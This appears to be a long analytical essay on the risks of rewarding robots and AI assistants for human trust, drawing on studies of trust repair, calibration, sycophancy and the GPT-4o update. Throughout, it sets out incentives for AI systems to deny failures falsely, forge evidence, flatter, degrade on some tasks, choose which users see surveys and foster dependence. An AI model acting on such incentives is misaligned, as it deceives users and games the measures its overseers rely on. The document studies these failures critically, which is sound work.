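The size of the 2021 bonus was a matter of judgement. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to set it so that the mission can't lose more than a chosen amount. They give every state of the mission a score, called its potential, which can be higher where trust is higher. After each round, the robot's added reward is the potential of the new state, multiplied by the discount factor g, minus the potential of the old one. When these rewards are discounted and added up, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel. The robot therefore can't gain extra reward by letting trust fall and then winning it back, as it could if it were rewarded for gains in trust but not penalized for losses.

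The cancellation also limits the damage to the mission. Let L be the expected mission reward that the robot gives up over N rounds because of the bonus. Then

L ≤ gᴺ(P′ − P),

where P′ is the expected potential at the end under the plan the robot follows with the bonus, and P is the same under the plan that would be best for the mission alone. A designer willing to lose 30 points scales the potentials until the right side can't exceed 30.

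In simulation, the robot made honest recommendations from a wider range of starting trust levels as the permitted loss rose from 0 to 30 and then to 300. The potential that Guo and colleagues used in these runs depended only on α, the tally of good experiences, so this bonus too rewarded correct advice. With a large bonus, however, missions that began with low trust became worth more to the robot than those that began with high trust. The bonus subtracts the potential of the starting state, so a robot that begins with little trust has more to gain. This is harmless if somebody else assigns the users, but a robot that could choose its own would have a reason to pick people who distrusted it.

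The bound covers only the mission reward and doesn't limit how the robot raises trust. These simulations didn't require such a limit, because the robot could raise trust only by giving correct advice.

### Trading trust against influence

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) added a trust term to the objective of a self-driving car and tested it with human drivers. The car has to merge repeatedly into the same driver's lane. Drivers who learn that it always gives way stop letting it in. Earlier controllers prevented this by making the car hard to predict, which made people trust it less. The new controller has one cost for losing influence and another for losing trust. The influence cost falls when the driver is unsure whether the car will yield. The trust cost falls when the driver can tell what the car will do, and falls slightly further if the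 driver expects it to be accommodating. A separate limit on collision risk applies however the two costs are balanced.

Thirty people drove a simulator through 20 merges against each of three versions of the car. Drivers gave the version that minimized only the trust cost a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but they took advantage of it, blocking it more as the merges went on. They gave the version that minimized only the influence cost a 2. The adaptive version switched from minimizing the trust cost to minimizing the influence cost when too many merges failed or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. It held drivers back about as well as the influence-only version, and they gave it a 3.

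Like the accuracy bonus, the trust cost did not measure anyone's trust. It rewarded the car for being predictable and accommodating, and the researchers asked about trust only afterwards. Simulated drivers took advantage of a version that predictably claimed the right of way about as much as they did of the accommodating one. Mun and colleagues concluded that the car's influence came from being unpredictable, so any version that stops drivers from taking advantage of it has to give up some of the predictability that makes them trust it.

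A robot can also aim for enough trust instead of as much as possible. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose this for search-and-rescue teams and call it "trust satisficing". The trust a team needs changes during a mission, since a robot that people trust to search an empty building may need more trust before it can help where lives are at stake. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build it, or it can hand more control to its human teammates so that the task requires less trust. If the robot's abilities have become a poor match for the task, it should lower people's trust. Aiming for enough trust removes the incentive to increase it without limit, but doesn't settle how a robot may raise or lower it. Webb and Hunt leave value judgments to people.

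### What a robot says after it fails

Most of the robots described so far could respond to a failure only by performing better next time. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that responded with a message. Participants played hospital workers who had to get medicine to patients' rooms. In each of 60 trials, they could send the robot on its own or steer it remotely. On its own it failed 25% of the time, and after a failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The short explanation named a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers. The long one added detail and described what staff were doing to fix the fault. The third was an apology with a promise that it wouldn't happen again. The fourth was a denial that blamed something else, such as wrong information about the room.

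In the model, which was estimated from the choices of 16 people, trust is either high or low. The first two columns of figures below give estimates of how trust changes after a failure and a message.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust survives | Chance that low trust becomes high | Expected deliveries before high trust drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 | 33 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 | 24 |
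| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 | 15 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 | 12 |

The last column is calculated from the failure rate. High trust never dropped after a successful delivery, so it can drop only after a failure. The chance of losing it on any one delivery is 0.25 × 0.12, or 3%, with denial (about once in 33 deliveries) and 0.25 × 0.33, or about 8%, with an apology. These figures assume the person keeps sending the robot out on its own, because steering it herself usually lowered her trust too.

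A robot that maximized trust under this model would deny its failures while people trusted it and give long explanations once they didn't. If people always sent it out alone, their trust in it would be high 86% of the time in the long run, compared with 74% for a robot that always gave the long explanation. To follow this policy, the robot needs only an estimate of the person's current trust, which the model provides. Mangalindan and colleagues plan to use the model to develop an optimal policy for managing trust, so the robot's behavior will depend heavily on what they choose to optimize.

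Keeping trust high didn't serve the participants very well. They earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. With a 25% failure rate, sending it alone earned 12.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than steering. People with high trust nevertheless sent it alone on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. The robot would have had to succeed 87% of the time for this to earn as many points as steering. Steering took effort that the score didn't count, so relying on the robot may have been more sensible than it looks from the points alone. But a denial that kept trust high also kept people choosing the option that earned them fewer points.

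The paper advises against denial when it deceives people or shifts blame from a robot that is at fault, but considers a truthful denial acceptable. A reward for trust doesn't make that distinction. The worker counting pills can't see whether anybody was waiting in the patient's room, so a false denial may protect trust just as well as a true one.

These estimates rest on very little data. Sixteen people completed 960 trials, which would have produced about 240 failures if participants had never steered the robot themselves. Those failures are split across four messages and two levels of trust, so the difference between 0.88 for denial and 0.83 for a short explanation could easily be due to chance. The difference between denial and apology is larger, but it also needs a bigger study.

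### Once robots can talk

If a robot can change people's trust only through its work, a reward for trust looks much like a reward for good work. Most computational models of trust encourage that view. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) points out that they rely mainly on performance and sometimes overlook psychological influences. Performance does affect trust. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, further successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. A silent robot has few ways to win trust it doesn't deserve, though it can choose which of its weaknesses people see, as the table-clearing simulation showed.

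Speech and facial expressions give a robot more ways to affect trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's facial and audio expressions after its errors repaired lost trust but only partly repaired people's beliefs about its reliability. A pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), compared a robot that adapted its conversation and help to the state of the interaction with one that gave only direct answers when prompted. Where communication worked well enough, people trusted the responsive robot more, although the accuracy of their joint work didn't reliably differ. The responsive robot may have been more pleasant or less tiring to work with, which would be a fair reason to like it but a weaker reason to expect it to get the task right.

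Talking can also make trust more accurate. A robot arm that could say it was likely to drop the glass wouldn't need to convey this by dropping bottles. But an arm rewarded for trust would have little reason to give that warning, and if it could preserve trust after a failure by talking, it would have less reason to avoid failing. On the delivery robot's figures, switching from apologies to denials preserves trust for as long as cutting the failure rate from 25% to 9% would. A language model trained on its users' ratings has a similar choice between changing the message and fixing the fault, and for both systems changing the message is likely to be easier.

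## Choosing the target: more trust, accurate trust or trustworthiness

Guo and colleagues' simulated robot earned a "trust-seeking" bonus for giving correct advice, whatever the person felt about the robot. A designer can deliberately replace a reward for gaining trust with a reward for trust that matches the system's reliability, for trust that results from its reliability, or for deserving trust whether or not anyone gives it.

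One argument for rewarding more trust is that people sometimes underuse good systems, as operators did when they rejected automated controllers in paper mills. Another is that the designer has only one thing to measure. But the same reward encourages trust in the system for tasks it does badly.

### Trust that matches reliability

Calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand, is a common goal in research on trust in AI. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) cites several works which hold that matching trust to a system's capabilities protects users from trusting it too much or too little.

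To measure calibration, a designer has to put trust and reliability on the same scale. Let r be the share of attempts at a task that the system gets right, and t the share that the user expects it to get right. Trust involves more than this expectation, but only the expectation can be accurate or inaccurate. The error on a task is |t − r|, and the overall error is the average across tasks.

Suppose an assistant's reliability is 0.95 for repairing spreadsheet formulas, 0.70 for summarizing contracts, and 0.30 for answering questions about local building rules. The table shows the error for three users, again with invented numbers.

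| User's trust | Gap on spreadsheets | Gap on contracts | Gap on building rules | Mean trust | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 throughout | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 throughout | 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Accurate on each task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

A reward for more trust is highest for the user whose trust is least accurate. A user with accurate trust would have a mean trust 0.15 lower than the first user's, so a system that maximizes trust would try to prevent users from becoming accurate. If the target is calibration, the assistant gains by admitting that it is bad at building rules.

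The designer has to measure the gap between trust and reliability separately for each task. A user who trusts the assistant at 0.65 on every task is right about its average reliability, but her error is still 0.23 because she trusts it too little with spreadsheets and far too much with building rules.

The system can also close a gap by changing its own performance. If the first user's trust stays at 0.80, the assistant can let its reliability with spreadsheets fall from 0.95 to 0.80, which reduces the mean error from 0.25 to 0.20. Learning the building rules would reduce the error further, but that is harder than getting worse at spreadsheets.

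Scoring each answer instead of each task removes part of this incentive. The Brier score, a standard way to judge weather forecasts, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Here the penalty would be (1 − t)² for a right answer and t² for a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest when t equals r, so this score still favours accurate trust, and the designer doesn't need to know r in advance. If a user's trust is 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one, so the assistant no longer gains by getting worse. But if her trust is 0.3, the penalty is 0.49 for a right answer and only 0.09 for a wrong one. The assistant would then score better by giving her wrong answers, which would make her distrust accurate. A separate bonus of more than 1 for every right answer would fix this, since being right never adds more than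 1 to the penalty.

The mean error also treats too much trust and too little as equally bad, though too much can run a ship aground and too little may only leave a controller unused. Suppose the designer counts excess trust three times as heavily. Among users who trust the assistant equally on every task, the one with the lowest weighted error now has a trust level of 0.30. Her weighted error is 0.35, compared with 0.65 for a user at 0.80. If it is easier to change a user's general opinion of the assistant than to teach her how its reliability differs between tasks, the assistant will talk her out of using it for spreadsheets.

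No adjustment to the formula accounts for how the user formed her expectation. Suppose her trust in the contract summaries is 0.5. The assistant could show her a fair sample of its past summaries with the mistakes marked, invent an independent audit that found 70% of the summaries correct, or flatter her into trusting them more. Each method brings her trust to 0.70 and the error to zero.

### Trust with the right cause

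The fair sample and the flattery differ in what causes the user's trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) includes this cause in its definition of warranted trust. The paper uses "contract" for any behaviour that the user counts on, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A user trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes that it can and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the system's ability to keep the contract could change her trust.

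Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a well-designed interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce better interfaces and better models, so the model she trusts will often be good. But she would trust it just as much if somebody made the model worse and left the interface alone, so her trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. They also cite a case in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy. Rewarding trust makes a good interface a less reliable sign of a good model, because training can then improve the interface without improving the model.

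Calibrated trust and warranted trust can differ, although some writers use the terms interchangeably. The difference shows in how much each user would trust the system at several levels of reliability, including levels it doesn't have.

| User | Trust if reliability were 0.3 | Trust if it were 0.7 | Trust if it were 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmed by the system's manner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Influenced by both manner and results | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
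| Influenced only by results | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the actual reliability is 0.7, the charmed user's trust is perfectly calibrated but unwarranted. The user who responds to both manner and results trusts the system too much, but her trust is warranted because it would fall if the system got worse. A designer who wants trust like the last user's must require that it be both calibrated and warranted.

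Warrant alone is also a weak requirement because the definition sets no minimum for how much trust has to change. Even a charmed user would probably lose trust if the assistant began producing gibberish, and on a literal reading that makes her trust warranted. Jacovi and colleagues treat the size of the change as a sign of how much of the trust is warranted. This helps, but a designer still has to decide how small a drop in reliability the user should notice.

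A contract can be narrower than "give correct answers". Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Suppose a credit-scoring model is correct for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. A loan officer who knows this can use its scores for salaried applicants, though its overall accuracy of 50% would give her no reason to use it.

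Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or has a long record of correct diagnoses. An AI system can similarly show its reasoning or its results. Showing the reasoning works only if the user understands how the system actually reached its answer and knows what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree without knowing whether its reasoning is medically sound. Results are informative only if the test cases resemble the cases the user will bring to the system.

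A system that chooses what evidence to show users can make their trust reasonable even when the system isn't trustworthy. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish trust that is reasonable given the user's evidence from trust in something that is actually trustworthy. A user who reads a convincing but forged audit has good reason to trust the assistant, so rewarding the assistant for reasonable trust would reward the forgery. Manzini and colleagues say that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but that users have to go by the evidence they have.

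### Competence and alignment

A user can judge correctly what an assistant can do and still be wrong about whose interests it serves. Manzini and colleagues therefore separate competence, the ability to do what users expect, from alignment with users' values and interests. Alignment here combines integrity and benevolence from Mayer and colleagues' scheme. They apply both criteria to the assistant and to its developer, so a user has four things to judge.

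The assistant and the developer can fail separately. A medical assistant that learned from a forum where non-experts discuss their symptoms may give persuasive but unsafe advice, though its developer did not intend this. A travel assistant may favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to its users. That assistant works as its developer intended, but the developer's interests conflict with the user's. A well-meaning developer may also lack the skill to make its product safe, a problem that Manzini and colleagues think the literature on trust often neglects.

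The travel assistant can pass a calibration test that covers only competence. Suppose it books a suitable room 95% of the time but finds the best available deal only 40% of the time because of the payments. A user who trusts it to do each 95% of the time is right about the rooms but 55 percentage points too high about the deals. If the developer measures only whether the rooms are suitable, her trust looks perfectly calibrated. *Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on theories that define trustworthiness by a system's function, describes the general problem. A system can perform its function reliably and still be untrustworthy if that function works against the person who trusts it.

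Users find it harder to check an assistant's alignment than its competence. They usually don't know what the developer optimized the assistant for or which safety tests it ran, and a friendly manner can make them feel that the assistant is on their side. Schneier expects people to mistake AI services for friends and companies to exploit the mistake. According to Manzini and colleagues, people form emotional bonds with AI systems even when they know they are dealing with a machine, so a notice saying "I am an AI" may not be enough. The researchers want evidence of alignment from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. An auditor, for example, can search a company's accounts for payments from hotels that a traveller has no way to see.

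### Leaving trust out of the reward

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is the wrong aim, because trust is good only when people place it in those who deserve it. Hasselbalch and Søe make a similar argument about AI and would shift the emphasis to trustworthiness. They define a trustworthy party as one that is competent at what others trust it to do and committed to doing it. A designer who followed this advice would reward accuracy, honesty about uncertainty and service to the user's interests, but would leave the user's trust out of the objective so that the system got no reward for raising trust through flattery.

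Giacomo Zanotti gives three reasons for aiming for trustworthiness rather than trust, according to *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, a summary of his paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. Trust depends on many non-rational influences that may have little to do with whether a system deserves it. Some common ways of encouraging it, such as giving a system human-like features, are ethically questionable. Trust can also lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are often unknown.

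A reward for warranted trust might avoid the problems with irrational influences and human-like design. The point about monitoring is harder to answer because it also applies to accurate trust. Suppose an update lowers an assistant's reliability from 0.95 to 0.70. A user who checks one answer in ten would go from finding a mistake about once in 200 answers to about once in 33, so she may notice the change. A user who had stopped checking because the assistant deserved her trust would miss it. *Caveat usor* (2023) argues that we should never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed, because any judgement that it is trustworthy can be wrong.

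The main objection to targeting trustworthiness is that a system can deserve trust and go unused. Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly on their own. If they consult an assistant that is right 95% of the time on a fifth of the questions, they get 67% right. If they consult one that is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, they get 80% right. The less reliable assistant does more good because people use it more. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust may be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technologies disadvantaged. If assistants become a way to access healthcare or government services, those groups could fall further behind.

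This is a serious drawback, but it could also become an excuse for manipulation. In the same example, if flattery persuaded people to consult the better assistant on four-fifths of the questions, they would get 88% right. A designer who rewarded only users' results would therefore reward flattery that worked. Instead, people outside the training process, such as independent testers or doctors, could show users what the system can do. That would probably be slower than letting the system persuade them, but the system would gain no reward from misleading users about itself.

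Some people also have good reasons to avoid a system that works well. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that good design alone shouldn't persuade someone to trust a system if the social context suggests that others are using it against her interests. A benefits claimant could reasonably distrust an accurate fraud detector if the agency treats every flag as proof of guilt. Making her trust the detector would help the agency more than it would help her.

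Rewarding trustworthiness also requires a way to score it. If human raters judge whether answers are honest and helpful, their impressions determine the reward, and a system can learn to seem honest and helpful to them. The designer has then unintentionally made trust part of the objective again. Answer keys avoid this problem for checkable facts, but there is no answer key for whether advice served the user's interests.

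*In AI We Trust* argues that AI systems can be reliable but never trustworthy, because they have no goodwill and nobody can hold them responsible. It says we should demand trustworthiness from the organizations that use them instead. A designer can reward accurate answers whether or not AI systems can be trustworthy, but the paper is right that part of the problem lies outside the system, since no reward function for the travel assistant will stop its developer from selling hotel placements.

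### Rewarding a system for responding to trust

In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), the philosopher Melvin Chen would keep people's esteem in the reward to encourage trustworthy behaviour. He borrows a mechanism from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which people want others to think well of them, so someone who knows that others are counting on him has a reason not to let them down. Chen calls the disposition to act on that reason trust-responsiveness, and proposes to give AI systems something like it.

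His example is a credit-scoring system. Lenders who use the system would rate it much as guests rate hotels, and so would well-informed outsiders such as economists and government agencies. In symbols, the reward for a decision would be

R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ,

where e is the esteem that each rater reports and w is a weight that depends on how highly others regard that rater. Chen also suggests having the system observe a trustworthy human credit scorer and infer a reward function that would explain her decisions, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

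Adding outside raters improves on users' ratings alone. An economist who examines thousands of decisions can find a bias that no single lender would notice, and a system's pleasant manner is less likely to sway her. But R still rises with esteem, however the system wins it. Chen rejects another form of trust-engineering, giving systems the smiling or babyish faces that people instinctively trust, because a face doesn't make a system more trustworthy. Yet R would reward a system for choosing such a face for itself if the face raised its ratings. In a footnote, Chen acknowledges that systems can exploit flaws in a reward, but replies that all AI research faces this problem and that a proposal needn't be foolproof to deserve consideration. That reply is fair for faulty ratings, but it doesn't cover a face that really does raise people's esteem, because those ratings would accurately report what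 people think.

The choice of raters matters too, and Chen's example doesn't count the borrowers' esteem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, and the system approves only the 300 safest, of whom 3 default. It has turned away 603 people who would have repaid. Those applicants know they would have repaid, but the lenders see only the three defaults and perhaps a disappointing number of loans. They never learn which rejected applicants were good risks.

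A reward closer to trust-responsiveness would take the user's trust as given and penalize failure more when trust is higher. For example, the penalty for a wrong answer could be 1 + t, where t is the user's trust. A system with a reliability of 0.9 would then lose an average of 0.18 per answer with a user who trusts it at 0.8, and 0.12 with one who trusts it at 0.2. This would encourage the system to take the most care with the users who rely on it most, but also to reduce their trust. The designer could remove the second incentive by measuring trust before each session and training on each session separately, so that lowering a user's trust in one session earns no reward in later ones.

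*(E)-Trust and Its Function* objects that narrow AI systems can't respond to trust, so people should instead trust those who can respond to it and take responsibility. A system with a cost of 1 + t responds only to a number. That could make it more careful, but the user would still have no one to hold responsible when it failed her.

### What the designer has to know

The targets differ in how much a designer has to find out before she can use them.

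| Target | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|
| More trust | How much people trust the system |
| Calibrated trust | How much they trust it with each task, and either its reliability on that task or whether each answer was right |
| Warranted trust | How much their trust would change if the system became better or worse at keeping a stated contract |
| Trustworthiness | What serves the users' interests, and whether the system and its developer act accordingly |
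| Esteem of others | Whose opinions should count, and whether those people can see the system's failures |

Even reliability is hard to measure precisely. If a system gets 70 of 100 test cases right, its true reliability could easily be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.79, so the designer can't tell whether a user's trust level of 0.75 is too high. She would need about 2,000 cases to narrow the range to two percentage points either way, and would have to repeat the test after every update. To measure warranted trust, she needs to know how users would react to a system they aren't using, which ordinary records don't show.

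Some tasks have no agreed measure of success. When a user asks whether to leave her husband, nobody can say how often the assistant's advice on such questions is right, so no level of trust in it counts as calibrated. The designer can still reward the assistant for telling her that nobody has tested this kind of advice.

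## Measuring trust: what ratings and behaviour reward

To reward trust, a designer has to turn it into a number, either by asking people about it or by recording what they do. Questionnaires are slow and cover few users. Thumbs-up clicks, return visits and the share of advice that people follow are easier to collect, and the developer of a popular chatbot can record them across millions of conversations. All of these tend to rise when a system improves, but studies from 2025 and 2026 show that several also rise when a system agrees with its users too readily.

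### Questionnaires

The simplest questionnaire is a single question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?" Longer ones add questions about the system, such as whether it is reliable. Everett and colleagues point out that answers to the longer ones describe perceived trustworthiness as well as trust, and they doubt that researchers can or should fully separate the two. Using these answers as a reward is a problem because users can think a system is reliable when it isn't.

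Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophancy affects the answers. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

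In two of the three experiments that followed, participants imagined being in a dilemma adapted from such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable version, in points on scales that run up to 7.

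| Rating | First imagined dilemma (804 people) | Second imagined dilemma (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

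In the live chats, the instructions fixed the model's verdict before the participant described the quarrel. Neither version could judge who was right, so better judgement can't explain the difference in trust. In the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the ratings of performance trust covered how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model was. One conversation about a family argument offers little evidence of any of these, but people rated the model higher on them if it had taken their side. They also described both versions as "objective" or "fair" about equally often, so asking users whether an assistant is objective wouldn't have told the two apart.

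The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned, and an honest adviser who criticized them more gently might lose less trust.

A warm, informal tone made no clear difference to how participants rated the quality of the advice or the competence of its source. But training a model to sound warmer can make it more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to convey the same content more warmly, and trained five models on the result. They asked the models questions with known answers, including medical exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points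 higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 when the user sounded sad.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say in their announcement of the *Nature* version that warmth makes chatbots up to 30% less accurate, but that figure describes the worst cases. The average effect is still large, given that the models had learned no new falsehoods. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one. A developer who checked only those tests and a satisfaction survey could easily miss the problem. The study didn't measure users' trust, so we don't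 know how much trust the warmth would have gained.

### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply enough to click, usually before finding out whether it was any good. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these clicks a larger role in training GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

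OpenAI's GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The existing rewards had kept sycophancy in check, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

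With invented numbers, it is easy to see how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply scores higher only if

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which means that w must be below one third. At a weight of 0.3 training favours candour, and at 0.4 it favours flattery. The developer has made only a small change to the reward, but the model now learns the opposite behaviour.

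The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions by giving each to a different group of users. OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style and hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations didn't catch the problem either.

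After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to change its training techniques and the model's standing instructions to discourage sycophancy, and to build more guardrails for honesty. It also said its safety work would give more attention to people who use ChatGPT for personal advice. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A developer could still use the data to find faults for people to investigate, without rewarding the model for getting a thumbs-up.

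### Which conversations users rate highly

The GPT-4o update lasted a few days, and OpenAI's account of it gives no figures for how users rated harmful replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over about a year. They focused on conversations that could disempower a user, meaning conversations that could lead her to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. To protect privacy, they had a language model classify the conversations.

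Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. This potential usually arose because the assistant endorsed what the user already believed, and rarely because it made something up. In some conversations it replied "CONFIRMED" to people who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them.

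To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user were rated thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held whether the potential disempowerment involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions, and in every subject area the researchers checked.

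They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up was well below average where people had acted against their values in this way, but above average where they had come to believe something false. Most people in the second group still held the belief and showed no regret, so they had no reason to complain.

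The study can't show that the harmful replies caused the high ratings. People who want an assistant to agree with them may rate it generously whatever it says, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so it might reflect something else the assistant did well. But if users had noticed these patterns and disliked them, their ratings should have been lower.

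### Return visits and following advice

People return to a system because it is useful, but also out of habit or because they have nobody else to ask. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude compulsively, in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about work, health, parenting and even whether to shower or eat first. Some kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently. Rewarding an assistant for visits would give it the highest scores for users like these.

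Good advice can also reduce visits. If an assistant persuades a woman to apologize to her brother, she may never need to discuss their quarrel again, but if it tells her she was right, the quarrel and her conversations about it may continue.

Following advice seems closer to trust, since it exposes people to harm if the advice is bad. Psychologists measure this by recording whether people rely on a system, delegate a task to it or revise a judgement after hearing from it. Everett and colleagues also describe experiments adapted from the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to give back. The result is hard to interpret when the second player is an AI system, because the system is unlikely to value money as a person would.

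Rewarding compliance encourages an assistant to recommend what users already intend to do, because that advice is the easiest to get them to follow. Suppose 70 of 100 users want to send an angry message. An assistant that tells everyone to send it might get 70 to comply, while one that suggests waiting a day might get 40. The designer could correct for this by counting only users who changed their minds, but that would reward the assistant for persuading people, whether or not its advice was right.

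Compliance can also differ from the trust people report in questionnaires, as in the preprint on AI moral advisers. In the second imagined-dilemma experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those who thought it came from an AI system trusted its source less, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 for morals, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dilemma about as much. Clearly labelling a chatbot as AI could therefore lower its trust score without making its users any harder to mislead.

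### Combining several indicators

Kirchner and von Wendt expected a trust-maximizer to cheat on any single measure, for example by bribing or forcing people to give the right answers in a survey. To reduce the risk, they suggested rewarding several indicators together, including how often people interact with the system and whether they follow its recommendations. The system would then get less reward for a bribe that changes only the survey answers.

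How much this helps depends on whether the indicators go wrong for different reasons. Call the part of an indicator that doesn't reflect the system's trustworthiness its error. If every indicator's error has variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then the average of n indicators has an error variance of

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the errors in four indicators are unrelated, averaging the indicators cuts the error variance to 25% of that of a single indicator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the variance only to 70%, and adding more indicators can't bring it below 60%. The shared error is a bigger problem in training than these figures suggest, because training favours whatever raises the average most.

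Dependence is a likely source of shared error, because someone who feels unable to decide without an assistant will probably rate it highly, visit often and do what it recommends. The table gives an invented example, in points on each indicator's 100-point scale.

| What the system learns to do | Survey | Thumbs-up | Return visits | Advice followed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer more accurately | +4 | +3 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
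| Show the survey only to satisfied users | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Make users dependent | +5 | +6 | +12 | +9 | +8 |

If the designer rewards only the survey, the system gains most by choosing who sees the survey. Averaging the four indicators removes that advantage, but it also widens the lead of dependence over accuracy, from 5 points against 4 on the survey alone to 8 against 3 on the average.

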